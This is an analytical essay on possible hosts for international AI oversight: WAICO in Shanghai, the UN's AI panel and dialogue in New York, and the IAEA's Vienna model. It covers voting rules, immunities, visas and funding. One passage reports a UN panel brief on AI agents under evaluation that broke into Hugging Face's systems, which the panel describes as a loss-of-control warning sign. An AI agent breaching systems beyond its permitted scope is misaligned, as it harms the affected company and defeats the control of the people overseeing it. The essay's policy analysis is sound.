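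China and Russia have completed their domestic procedures, so WAICO would need only one more ratification to start, while the investment-law centre would need at least 20 in total. China set an equally low threshold for the International Organization for Mediation, which it founded in Hong Kong. States signed that convention in May 2025, and the organisation opened in October. WAICO could start just as quickly, before most of its declared founders have joined.

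### What the agreement provides

According to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI that serves people available to everyone, to widen cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without it, and to deal with risks jointly.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its tasks. It will run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members, so that a health ministry in Togo, for example, might find a Chinese or Brazilian supplier for a diagnostic tool. It will train people, encourage open-source software and scientific cooperation, and try to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also meant to cooperate with other international organisations and bring its work into line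 with the UN's. The civilian limit will be hard to apply to frontier models, since the same model can find software flaws for a hospital or for an army.

WAICO's two organs are a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chairperson at an annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and it can create subsidiary bodies. The chair's powers are still undefined, and Magliveras expects the Council to set them in its rules of procedure.

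Article 9 allows WAICO an unusually wide range of funding. Members pay annual contributions scaled to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and the Council may also consider their level of development. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects and accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each such gift, which may not distort WAICO's purposes or functions.

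Much will depend on that safeguard, because a company that sells AI systems could help pay for the organisation that introduces it to customers and coordinates the technical standards its products have to meet. The Council could refuse the money, or publish all gifts and keep donors out of standards work, but it has to write those rules itself. Magliveras mentions no ceiling on what one donor may give.

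Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications. Article 10 contains no criteria for admission. A member can leave under article 17 by giving at least a year's notice and paying what it owes, but this does little to help the organisation if it has problems with its host. WAICO's agreement names Shanghai as its seat, so a permanent move would presumably require an amendment.

### Counting the votes

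Under article 7 the Council needs two-thirds of all member states for a quorum and is supposed to decide by consensus. If consensus fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

With the 29 original signatories as members, at least 20 have to attend, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.33. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 percent.

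His figure would be right if one of the 20 abstained. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote for or against, and WAICO's Council may well adopt the same definition. A member that abstains would then count towards the quorum but not in calculating the majority. With 19 votes cast, 13 would be enough. If ten of the 20 abstained, seven votes would be enough, which is less than a quarter of the membership.

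The table gives the results for three possible sizes of WAICO, assuming that nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras also warns that in a WAICO of three members, one vote could be enough to pass a proposal, but this is true only if the other members present abstain. If two members attend and one votes for and one against, the proposal has only half the votes and fails. He is right that an organisation this small would hardly be multilateral.

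China has one vote, like Laos or Dominica, and no veto. It would need nine allies to block a proposal in a full Council of 29, and twelve in a Council of 38. It could in principle lose a vote in Shanghai to Russia and one other state. But votes are likely to be rare because the body must first exhaust every effort at consensus, and a host that pays for much of the work can do a good deal of persuading before a vote is called.

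Timing could matter more than the majorities. The first Council will have to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. Three or four states could do this before Brazil's or Indonesia's legislature has finished considering the treaty. Later members would need a two-thirds majority to change the rules. The early members could avoid this problem by adopting only provisional rules until, for example, half the signatories have ratified.

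### What China controls as host

Magliveras describes no provision on immunity or on a headquarters agreement. WAICO will need both, and China can grant them in a separate treaty, as it did for the New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed in 2014 to establish in Shanghai. The bank's headquarters agreement recognises its international legal personality and sets out its "status, immunities, privileges and facilities" in China (New Development Bank, 2022). China and the bank signed it in February 2016, some seven months after the bank opened.

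The bank is fair evidence that an organisation in Shanghai need not be under Chinese control. Its five founders put in equal capital and have equal votes, and its presidents have come from India and Brazil. But India and Brazil were large enough to insist on equal terms, and they paid for their equal shares. WAICO has one founder far richer than most of the others, many of which are joining in the hope of receiving help.

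A Chinese seat did not protect the bank from outside pressure either. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the bank suspended new transactions in Russia, even though Russia was a founder and China had not joined the Western sanctions. The bank borrows on international markets and had to avoid alarming lenders. WAICO will need far fewer dollars if members' contributions and Chinese money cover its costs, but that would make it more dependent on its host.

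A body that held model weights would need far more legal protection than an office that arranges training courses, for which ordinary immunities would probably be enough. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A headquarters agreement could exempt WAICO's premises and staff, but it would also have to cover the Chinese companies that ran its servers, and a foreign developer would have little way to check that the intelligence services complied. Chinese developers would have similar doubts about a laboratory in Washington.

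The host's location would also affect which chips a laboratory could use. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. A laboratory in Shanghai might have to run foreign models on Chinese chips, or apply for American licences for work the American government had not agreed to.

### How WAICO compares with other AI arrangements

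In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the proposal with 14 other arrangements for governing AI, ranging from loose declarations to the EU's AI Act. Their paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, bases the comparison on public documents.

They recorded how each arrangement admits members and rated its breadth from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. They gave up to two points for the emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. A separate score, from 0 to 5, awarded one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Finally, they rated how strongly each text stresses certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 apiece, and combined five of the ratings into an index:

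orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2.0, with full marks for breadth and development, while the EU's AI Act scored −2.0. The UN's new AI panel and dialogue, which the study treats as one case, scored 0. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. The only other case they place in this group is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023 and which scored +1.5.

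UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics comes close to sharing this corner. It also has full marks for breadth and development, and its score of +1.0 is half a point from the Chinese initiative's. That is the smallest difference the scale can register, so a second reader who rated one principle slightly differently could have scored the two equally. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested whether independent coders would agree. They also consider the objection that the International Telecommunication Union is open to all states and works on closing the digital divide, and reply that it is a technical agency and not a general rule-maker for AI. That is reasonable, but narrowing the category in this way makes it easier for WAICO to be alone in it.

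Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests, and they did not favor WAICO on readiness, giving it 1 out of 5 for machinery, tied with two declarations for the lowest score in the set. That score is now out of date because the agreement sets out a charter, voting rules and membership criteria, which would lift WAICO to at least 3. The agreement also provides for a secretariat and a budget, but neither exists yet. The timing also affects the orientation score, because the coders compared a new proposal's broad aims with texts that other governments had negotiated line by line.

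The study made three predictions that we can check against the signing. It expected members to be mainly developing countries, which looks right so far. It also expected no political condition for entry, and that looks right too, although the Council has no criteria for deciding on applications and could still turn a government away for political reasons. Third, it expected few members to also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, and Serbia hosted the partnership's 2024 summit. Kazakhstan, another founder of WAICO, seems to have joined them in June 2026, when it entered what Raimbekova (2026) called a "Global AI Partnership" in *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation*. These few cases do not refute a prediction of "little overlap", but they show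 that some governments see no need to choose between the two groups.

Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely help developing countries form common positions and take them to larger forums. They call it "less a rival rule-book than a caucus with an address". The 38 declared founders make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, a useful start for a caucus but far from a majority.

### For and against Shanghai

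Supporters say that existing bodies leave out most of the world. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, says that developing countries are badly under-represented and that governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology. Guterres similarly said in Shanghai that AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and called WAICO a natural development of China's 2023 initiative. The coding study gives this complaint some support, since six of the eight Western and like-minded arrangements it covers scored zero for development and none scored the maximum.

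Another argument for Shanghai, separate from development, is that worldwide oversight of AI has to include Chinese developers, and the Chinese government is more likely to cooperate with an organisation it founded than with one designed in Brussels or Washington. WAICO would give other governments equal votes and a permanent place to raise AI risks with China, under a treaty that commits it to dealing with those risks jointly.

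The main objection is that one country, China, conceived the organisation, made it part of its diplomacy and will house it. Magliveras calls WAICO multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state". The United States and the EU are absent. He suggests that the EU will never be interested because it already has its own AI law, but EU governments belong to several other bodies that deal with AI. Distrust of the host and reluctance to strengthen a forum that China leads are likelier reasons.

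Their absence matters because the strongest models come from American companies. WAICO's members could coordinate what they demand of those companies as customers, and 38 markets acting together would have some bargaining power, but they could not send inspectors to examine a model in California. An American government that wanted to dismiss WAICO's findings could also do so simply by citing its location in Shanghai.

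Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and, in September, the Finnish and Norwegian appeal to explore a new institution. They evidently did not think that joining WAICO had settled whether another institution was needed, although both may simply want to take part in every international discussion of AI, as smaller powers often do.

### Powers of oversight

None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a company, demand its data, test a model without permission or punish anyone. The function closest to oversight is aligning governance rules and technical standards. If the Council agreed on a standard for testing models before release, each member would have to put it into national law and enforce it, and Magliveras describes no penalty for a member that did neither.

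Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, and argues that the UN could then hardly ignore them in its own discussions. But he cites no article that obliges members to obey the Council, and members that include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia may find it hard to agree on binding rules by consensus. Voluntary standards are more plausible. They could still spread, particularly if suppliers had to meet them to use WAICO's matching platform.

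The Council could set up a testing unit under its power to create subsidiary bodies. Like the proposed centre in Vienna, the unit would depend on developers volunteering their models. American companies would have little reason to send theirs to Shanghai, so the unit would probably begin with Chinese models, including those that anyone can download. Testing Chinese models would be worthwhile because many poorer countries will rely on them. WAICO's staff would also be reporting on Chinese companies from offices that China provides, and developing countries would learn a lot about WAICO's independence from whether the unit could publish a bad result.

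Chinese officials have not proposed a unit of this kind. On November 9, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

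## The United Nations AI panel and dialogue, and the United States as host

Governments can create an AI body without choosing a city for it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI within the UN, as it had created the Technology Bank nine years earlier. Neither the panel nor the conference has its own seat or legal personality, so no government had to bid to host them. They rely on the UN's legal protection and depend on its relations with the United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters, has fallen far behind on its dues and objects to both bodies.

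### What resolution 79/325 created

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The dialogue lasts up to two days a year and brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

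The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

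The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. The United States let it pass, though it was willing to force votes that morning. It demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

By February 2026 the American position had hardened. When Guterres submitted his 40 nominees, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported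 the panel but objected to a Russian-nominated expert who, it said, helped manage a state-owned bank. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so about three in five member states voted for the panel.

### Staff, money and first publications

The panel has no office of its own. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York coordinates its secretariat, and the International Telecommunication Union in Geneva and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency in Paris, contribute staff. The staff organise meetings and help with drafting when the panel asks, but do not direct its scientific work. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

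The resolution told the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", with no new budget. It also invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, provided that the contributions were made public. In July 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) listed the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune. The panel's report disclosed no amounts or conditions. This barely satisfies the wording of the resolution, because readers cannot tell how much the panel relies on any one donor.

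Spain also offered to host the first in-person meeting of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which took place in Madrid in April. There is nothing sinister in this, but a panel without its own office or budget soon accepts hospitality from governments.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on July 1, less than four months after the members first met. It covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights, and warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

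In September the panel published its first brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned could lead to losing control of AI had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

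The panel released that brief in New York as world leaders arrived for the General Assembly, seven months after the American government voted against the panel. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, a prominent American company. This is good evidence that the panel can criticise the host's companies from inside the UN. It is weaker evidence about inspections, because the panel reviews research and has no right to enter OpenAI's offices or demand its logs.

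Neither body fits the definition of an oversight body, because the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and the dialogue has no regulatory powers. The panel also depends on outside evidence, which weakens its reports. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns in its preliminary report against letting developers assess their own systems, yet relies heavily on the developers' test results. A panel with access to the models could run its own tests, but the Assembly did not ask for that.

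### How the UN's immunity covers the panel

The resolution never mentions immunity, because it did not need to. It establishes the panel and the dialogue "within the United Nations", and the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946) already protects the organisation of which they are parts. The convention lets the UN sign contracts on the panel's behalf, and several of its other provisions match what a testing body would want from a host:

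- Courts cannot hear a claim against the UN unless it expressly waives its immunity, and even a waiver does not let anyone seize its assets.
- UN property is immune from search and confiscation "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and its archives are inviolable. In principle this covers files on a rented server.
- The UN can hold any currency and move money between countries without financial controls.
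- Import and export restrictions do not apply to articles that the UN needs for its official use. A UN laboratory could invoke this to obtain AI chips, although "articles" may not stretch to model weights sent over a network, and the American authorities might dispute both claims.

The panel's members are not UN employees, so the rules for officials do not cover them. Section 22 of the convention protects "experts on missions", meaning outsiders who do a job for the UN. They are immune from arrest while on mission, and they remain immune from lawsuits over what they said or wrote for it even after it ends. The Secretary-General can waive the immunity if keeping it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

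Panel members very probably qualify, because the International Court of Justice has read section 22 broadly. In 1989 the court applied it to Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian. A UN human rights body had asked him to write a report, and his government would not let him travel. In 1999 the court applied it to Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on judicial independence. Companies had sued him for defamation over a magazine interview, and Malaysian courts had let the case proceed. Section 22 would also be an obstacle for an AI company that sued a panel member over a critical brief.

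Mazilu's case also matters because an expert can be better protected at home than a delegate. Under section 15, a diplomat at a UN meeting cannot claim immunity against the diplomat's own country, but section 22 contains no such exception for experts. Immunity does not protect a professor's research grant, however, and governments and technology companies fund a good deal of AI research.

If the UN and a state disagree about the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which section 30 requires both sides to accept as decisive. The United States joined the convention only in 1970. Until then, it relied on its own statute on international organisations and a separate treaty about the UN headquarters.

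This protection is ample for a panel that reads published papers. A testing unit created by the same kind of resolution would have the same protection from its first day. The drawback is that the General Assembly can also abolish what it has created. Governments will review the panel and the dialogue in 2027, during the Assembly's 82nd session, and could close both even though the first panel members' terms run until February 2029.

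### Access to New York

The dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The second meeting is due in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, so American visa officers will be able to affect who attends.

The United States signed the Headquarters Agreement with the UN on June 26, 1947. Section 11 bars American authorities from impeding travel to the headquarters by members' representatives, UN officials, experts on missions, accredited journalists, recognised non-governmental organisations or anyone else the UN invites on official business. Under section 12, this applies regardless of relations between the visitor's government and the United States. Section 13 requires the United States to grant any visas these visitors need free of charge and "as promptly as possible". The United States may still confine visitors to the area around the headquarters,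 and it has at times limited Iranian diplomats to a few blocks of Manhattan.

Under Section 21, three arbitrators decide disputes that negotiation fails to settle. The Secretary-General names one, the US secretary of state names another, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses instead.

When Congress approved the agreement, it added a condition that nothing in the text weakened the right of the United States to safeguard its own security and control the entry of foreigners to places outside the headquarters area. American officials have treated this as a right to refuse visas on security grounds, but the UN has denied that the condition is part of the agreement. The dispute intensified in 1953 over representatives of non-governmental organisations. In the United Nations' *Status of Headquarters* (1953), the UN's chief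 lawyer warned Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld that accepting the American claim would let the host revoke any of the UN's rights on similar grounds.

### The attempt to close the PLO's office

The hardest test of the Headquarters Agreement concerned the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which the General Assembly had invited in 1974 to participate as an observer. The PLO opened an office in New York, outside the headquarters district. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which barred the PLO from keeping any office in the United States. The secretary of state had already said that closing the New York office would violate the agreement, but President Reagan signed the act as part of a larger law.

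The law was to take effect after 90 days. The Secretary-General invoked section 21 in January 1988, and in February the UN chose its arbitrator, but the United States did not name one. On March 2 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. Nine days later the American government announced that the attorney general felt bound to close the office "irrespective of any obligations" under the agreement, and it sued the PLO in New York.

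The International Court of Justice answered quickly, on April 26. The United States had argued that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely" while its own courts were considering the matter. The Court replied unanimously that such considerations could not override section 21, which was meant to settle disputes without first going to the host's courts. The Court ruled only on the duty to arbitrate and did not decide whether closing the office would break the agreement (International Court of Justice, *UN Headquarters Agreement/ PLO office*, 1988).

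The arbitration never took place. The crisis ended with the American lawsuit on June 29, when Judge Edmund Palmieri of the federal court in Manhattan refused to close the office. He held that Congress had not shown a clear intention to override the Headquarters Agreement, so he read the new law as not applying to the UN's invitees. The government did not appeal.

This was a victory for the UN, but it rested on an American judge's reading of an American statute. The same judgment reaffirmed that when a statute and a treaty directly conflict, American courts apply the later one, as Vassallo explains. If Congress had written that the act applied "notwithstanding the Headquarters Agreement", Palmieri would probably have had to order the office closed. The United States would still have breached its treaty, and the UN would have been left seeking an arbitration that its host had declined to join.

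### Visas for Arafat and Abbas

Five months after Palmieri's ruling, the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, applied for a visa to address the General Assembly. Secretary of State George Shultz refused it on November 26, 1988, citing the PLO's links to terrorism and the security condition of 1947. The UN's lawyers considered the refusal a clear breach because Arafat was coming at the UN's invitation.

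Arbitration would have come too late because the debate was only days away. The Assembly instead voted 154 to 2, with Britain abstaining, to move the debate to Geneva. Delegates had to cross the Atlantic for a three-day discussion, but Arafat spoke there on December 13 despite the United States' attempt to keep him from being heard.

In August 2025, before the Assembly's annual debate, the State Department denied or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other Palestinian officials. Staff of the permanent mission in New York received waivers. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5, with six abstentions, to let Abbas speak by video, which he did on September 25.

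Someone refused a visa can easily give a speech by video. Video is much less useful to negotiators, who settle things in corridors and over dinner, and no use to an inspector who has to examine a machine in person.

The May 2027 dialogue will involve negotiation, because its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Government delegates have the strongest claim to enter the United States. Researchers, campaigners and company engineers are at greater risk of being refused, because section 11 covers them only if they have a UN invitation or recognised status, and many travel on ordinary visitor visas. When President Trump barred most nationals of twelve countries in June 2025, the order exempted holders of diplomatic and UN visas but not ordinary visitors. A minister from one of those countries could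 therefore have been admitted to New York while a safety researcher critical of that minister was refused.

If visa refusals threatened to disrupt the meeting, the Assembly could pass a new resolution to move the dialogue back to Geneva. The 1988 precedent and the dialogue's existing rotation would make this fairly easy, whereas a laboratory full of computers could not be moved in the same way.

### Unpaid dues and withdrawals

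The United States can put more pressure on the UN as its largest contributor than as its host. It is assessed for 22 percent of the regular budget, which the General Assembly set at $3.45 billion for 2026. By UN officials' figures, it owed more than $4.6 billion at the start of February 2026: about $2.19 billion for the regular budget (including the 2026 charge), $2.4 billion for peacekeeping and $44 million for international tribunals. It paid about $160 million later that month, or 3.5 percent of what it owed.

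Guterres had warned governments in January that the UN could run out of cash by July, the month of the first dialogue. When he presented the panel's members, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked how an organisation with no money could support them. Guterres replied that he expected to find funding for a purpose of such wide interest. Asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said only that "obligations are obligations". He also wanted member states to change a rule that makes the UN credit them with unspent money even when it never received some of that money.

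The panel and the dialogue both met their July dates. They cost little, and other governments could pay for them, but they would then depend on those donors instead of on Washington. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. They also recommend separating the panel's science from the UN office that runs its secretariat, because that office has its own policies to promote. Pooling would be easy to adopt and would remove much of the suspicion about donor influence. A testing laboratory would need far more money than three governments and a foundation have offered so far, and it would need that money every year.

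The UN's main sanction for debtors is mild. A state loses its General Assembly vote when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. It can avoid this by paying just enough to stay below that amount, and the United States would keep its Security Council veto even if it lost its Assembly vote.

The United States has also been leaving international organisations altogether. On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to stop taking part in or funding 66 of them, 31 belonging to the UN system. They included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that the AI panel most resembles. They also included the UN department that helps run the New York technology forum alongside which the dialogue will meet in May. The United States left the World Health Organization two weeks later, and its withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect on December 31. UNESCO,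 which lends staff to the AI panel, has been getting about 8 percent of its money from the United States.

The AI panel was not on the January list, and it had no members at the time. The United States could not have formally left it, because states do not join a panel of individuals. The panel is part of the UN, whose members owe their share of the regular budget whether or not they voted for what it funds. This is an advantage of placing a body inside an existing organisation, since an unhappy government can refuse to pay or to listen but cannot withdraw from the body itself.

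### Universal membership without enforcement

Every country can attend the dialogue on formally equal terms and read the panel's reports on the day they appear. WAICO and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal each have the backing of fewer than 40 countries, while the UN's bodies cover all 193 member states, including the United States and China, where most frontier models are made. A government in Kenya or Paraguay that distrusts both American and Chinese assessments has some reason to accept one from the panel, whose 40 members were chosen by neither country.

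But near-universal participation makes decisions harder. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that inclusiveness gives the dialogue its legitimacy but also pushes it towards the lowest common denominator. The first dialogue ended with a non-binding 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who stressed the protection of children among other themes. Any common understandings from the second meeting will feed into further discussions.

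The panel avoids part of this problem because governments do not edit its work. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This lets them soften unwelcome findings, but it also makes the findings harder for them to disown. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. The AI panel leans towards scientific credibility, which is the better choice for a body writing about incidents a few weeks old, since line-by-line approval of the Hugging Face brief could have taken longer than the incident stayed relevant.

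The experts still have to explain how they reach agreement. Their preliminary report presented a broad consensus and noted that no member endorsed every point, but it did not show who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues ask for competing views to appear in the text. Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that first recommended the panel, so the criticism comes partly from a supporter of the panel.

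Reforming the panel's methods would not give it power over companies, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind them. The Security Council can bind every member state, and on September 23, 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council is the UN's only means of imposing compulsory rules, but the United States and China, whose companies those rules would mostly affect, can each veto any binding decision.

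National governments can act on the same companies immediately. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and reversed the order 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues cite the directive as an example of reckless executive discretion with no statutory process behind it. Governments whose hospitals or ministries used those models had no say in either decision. They could raise the matter at the dialogue in Geneva the following month, and the panel could study the shutdown's effects, but only officials in Washington could have ended it sooner.

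## The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna

Unlike the UN's AI panel, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter a site, take samples and compare the results with what a government has declared. The agency has worked from Vienna since it opened in 1957, and Austria cites it in offering to host an AI centre. Its history supports Austria's claim to be a good host. But a host contributes little to inspectors' work abroad, because the right to enter a plant in Japan or Iran comes from an agreement with that country.

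### Why governments chose Vienna

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Twelve governments, including those of the Soviet Union and India, worked on its statute in Washington in early 1956. By that autumn Vienna, Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro were candidates for the headquarters, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2013) also mentions New York and Stockholm. American atomic energy officials wanted the headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as their second choice.

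Austria had regained its independence only in 1955, when the four powers that had occupied it since 1945 left, and it declared permanent neutrality that October. In March 1956 its diplomats began asking UN members to support Vienna. *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, a U.S. Department of State memo, reported that by May the city was far in the lead, with backing from India, the Soviet bloc and many Western European countries. Geneva had better technical facilities and seemed acceptable to Moscow, but the memo warned that opposing Vienna would probably fail and would do the United States considerable political damage.

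Neutrality was useful to each bloc for different reasons. The American officials expected the Austrian ambassador to argue that Austria was militarily neutral but still part of the Western world, and that hosting the agency might help preserve its independence. The Soviet Union would get a headquarters close to its own sphere of influence and outside NATO, which Copenhagen could not offer. Governments also expected the agency to store large amounts of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, which Fischer notes was another reason to choose a neutral site between the blocs. Switzerland was also neutral but did not belong to the UN.

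A conference of 82 states in New York endorsed Vienna as the agency's seat in the autumn of 1956, and its first General Conference confirmed the choice a year later. By July 1959 the city's reputation had grown enough for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ask Austria to host a future organisation to control nuclear tests, as the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body* reported.

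Austria has another advantage as host because it has very little for the agency to inspect. It has never had nuclear weapons, and its law has prohibited nuclear power since 1978, according to the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA*. The agency therefore seldom has to choose between offending its host and reporting honestly on a nuclear plant. An AI inspectorate in Washington or Shanghai would often face a similar choice.

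The IAEA's relations with Austria have not always been warm. In 1970 the country's public broadcaster showed a satire that portrayed the agency as a venue for needless conferences and cocktail parties. The IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, complained to the foreign minister and tried to prevent a repeat, but the broadcaster showed it again.

### What Austria promised

The agency and Austria signed their headquarters agreement on December 11, 1957, ten weeks after the first General Conference opened, and began applying it on January 1, 1958. The agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), provides much of what a testing laboratory would need.

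Austrian law applies inside the headquarters, but the agency can make regulations there that override it. If Austria objects to a regulation, the regulation stays in force until the two sides settle the dispute. Austrian officials need the Director General's consent to enter on duty, and so does anyone serving court papers there. The agency's archives are inviolable wherever they are, and its official communications are immune from interception. If the electricity fails, Austria must give the agency's needs the same importance as those of its own essential services. A separate agreement covers the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside the city, which analyse samples that inspectors bring back.

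Section 27 protects the entry of delegates, staff and invited visitors in much the same terms as the UN's agreement with the United States, and neither sets a fixed deadline for visas. Austria cannot exclude these people because of their official work. It can expel them only for abusing their right of residence, and only after its foreign minister has approved the proceedings and consulted the delegate's government or the Director General.

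Staff have the usual immunity for official acts, even after they leave the agency, and senior officials have diplomatic status. Austrian employees have weaker protection, because section 48 gives them most of these immunities only to the extent recognised by international law as Austria accepts it.

Austria conceded more to the IAEA over its own security than the United States did to the UN. Under section 47 of the headquarters agreement, Austria must approach the IAEA and agree with it on any security measures that would affect the agreement. The agreement ends only if both sides consent or the agency moves its permanent headquarters out of Austria.

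Three arbitrators decide disputes that negotiation does not settle, and the two sides choose them in the same way as under the UN's agreement with the United States. But the text does not provide for a government that refuses to name its arbitrator, as the United States did in the dispute over the PLO's office. A new agreement could close this gap by letting the president of the International Court of Justice appoint any missing arbitrator.

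### From a signature to the Security Council

The agency's power to inspect comes from separate safeguards agreements, under which it verifies that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

1. The state signs a safeguards agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.
2. It declares its material and the design of its plants, keeps records and reports changes.
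3. It admits inspectors, who measure the material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. The state can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors working there.
4. The inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who must inform the Board of Governors, on which 35 states now sit.
5. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. If so, it can order the state to put matters right and must report the case to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's help.
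6. The Security Council can impose sanctions or other measures, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

The calculation behind the third step is simple bookkeeping:

unaccounted-for material = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

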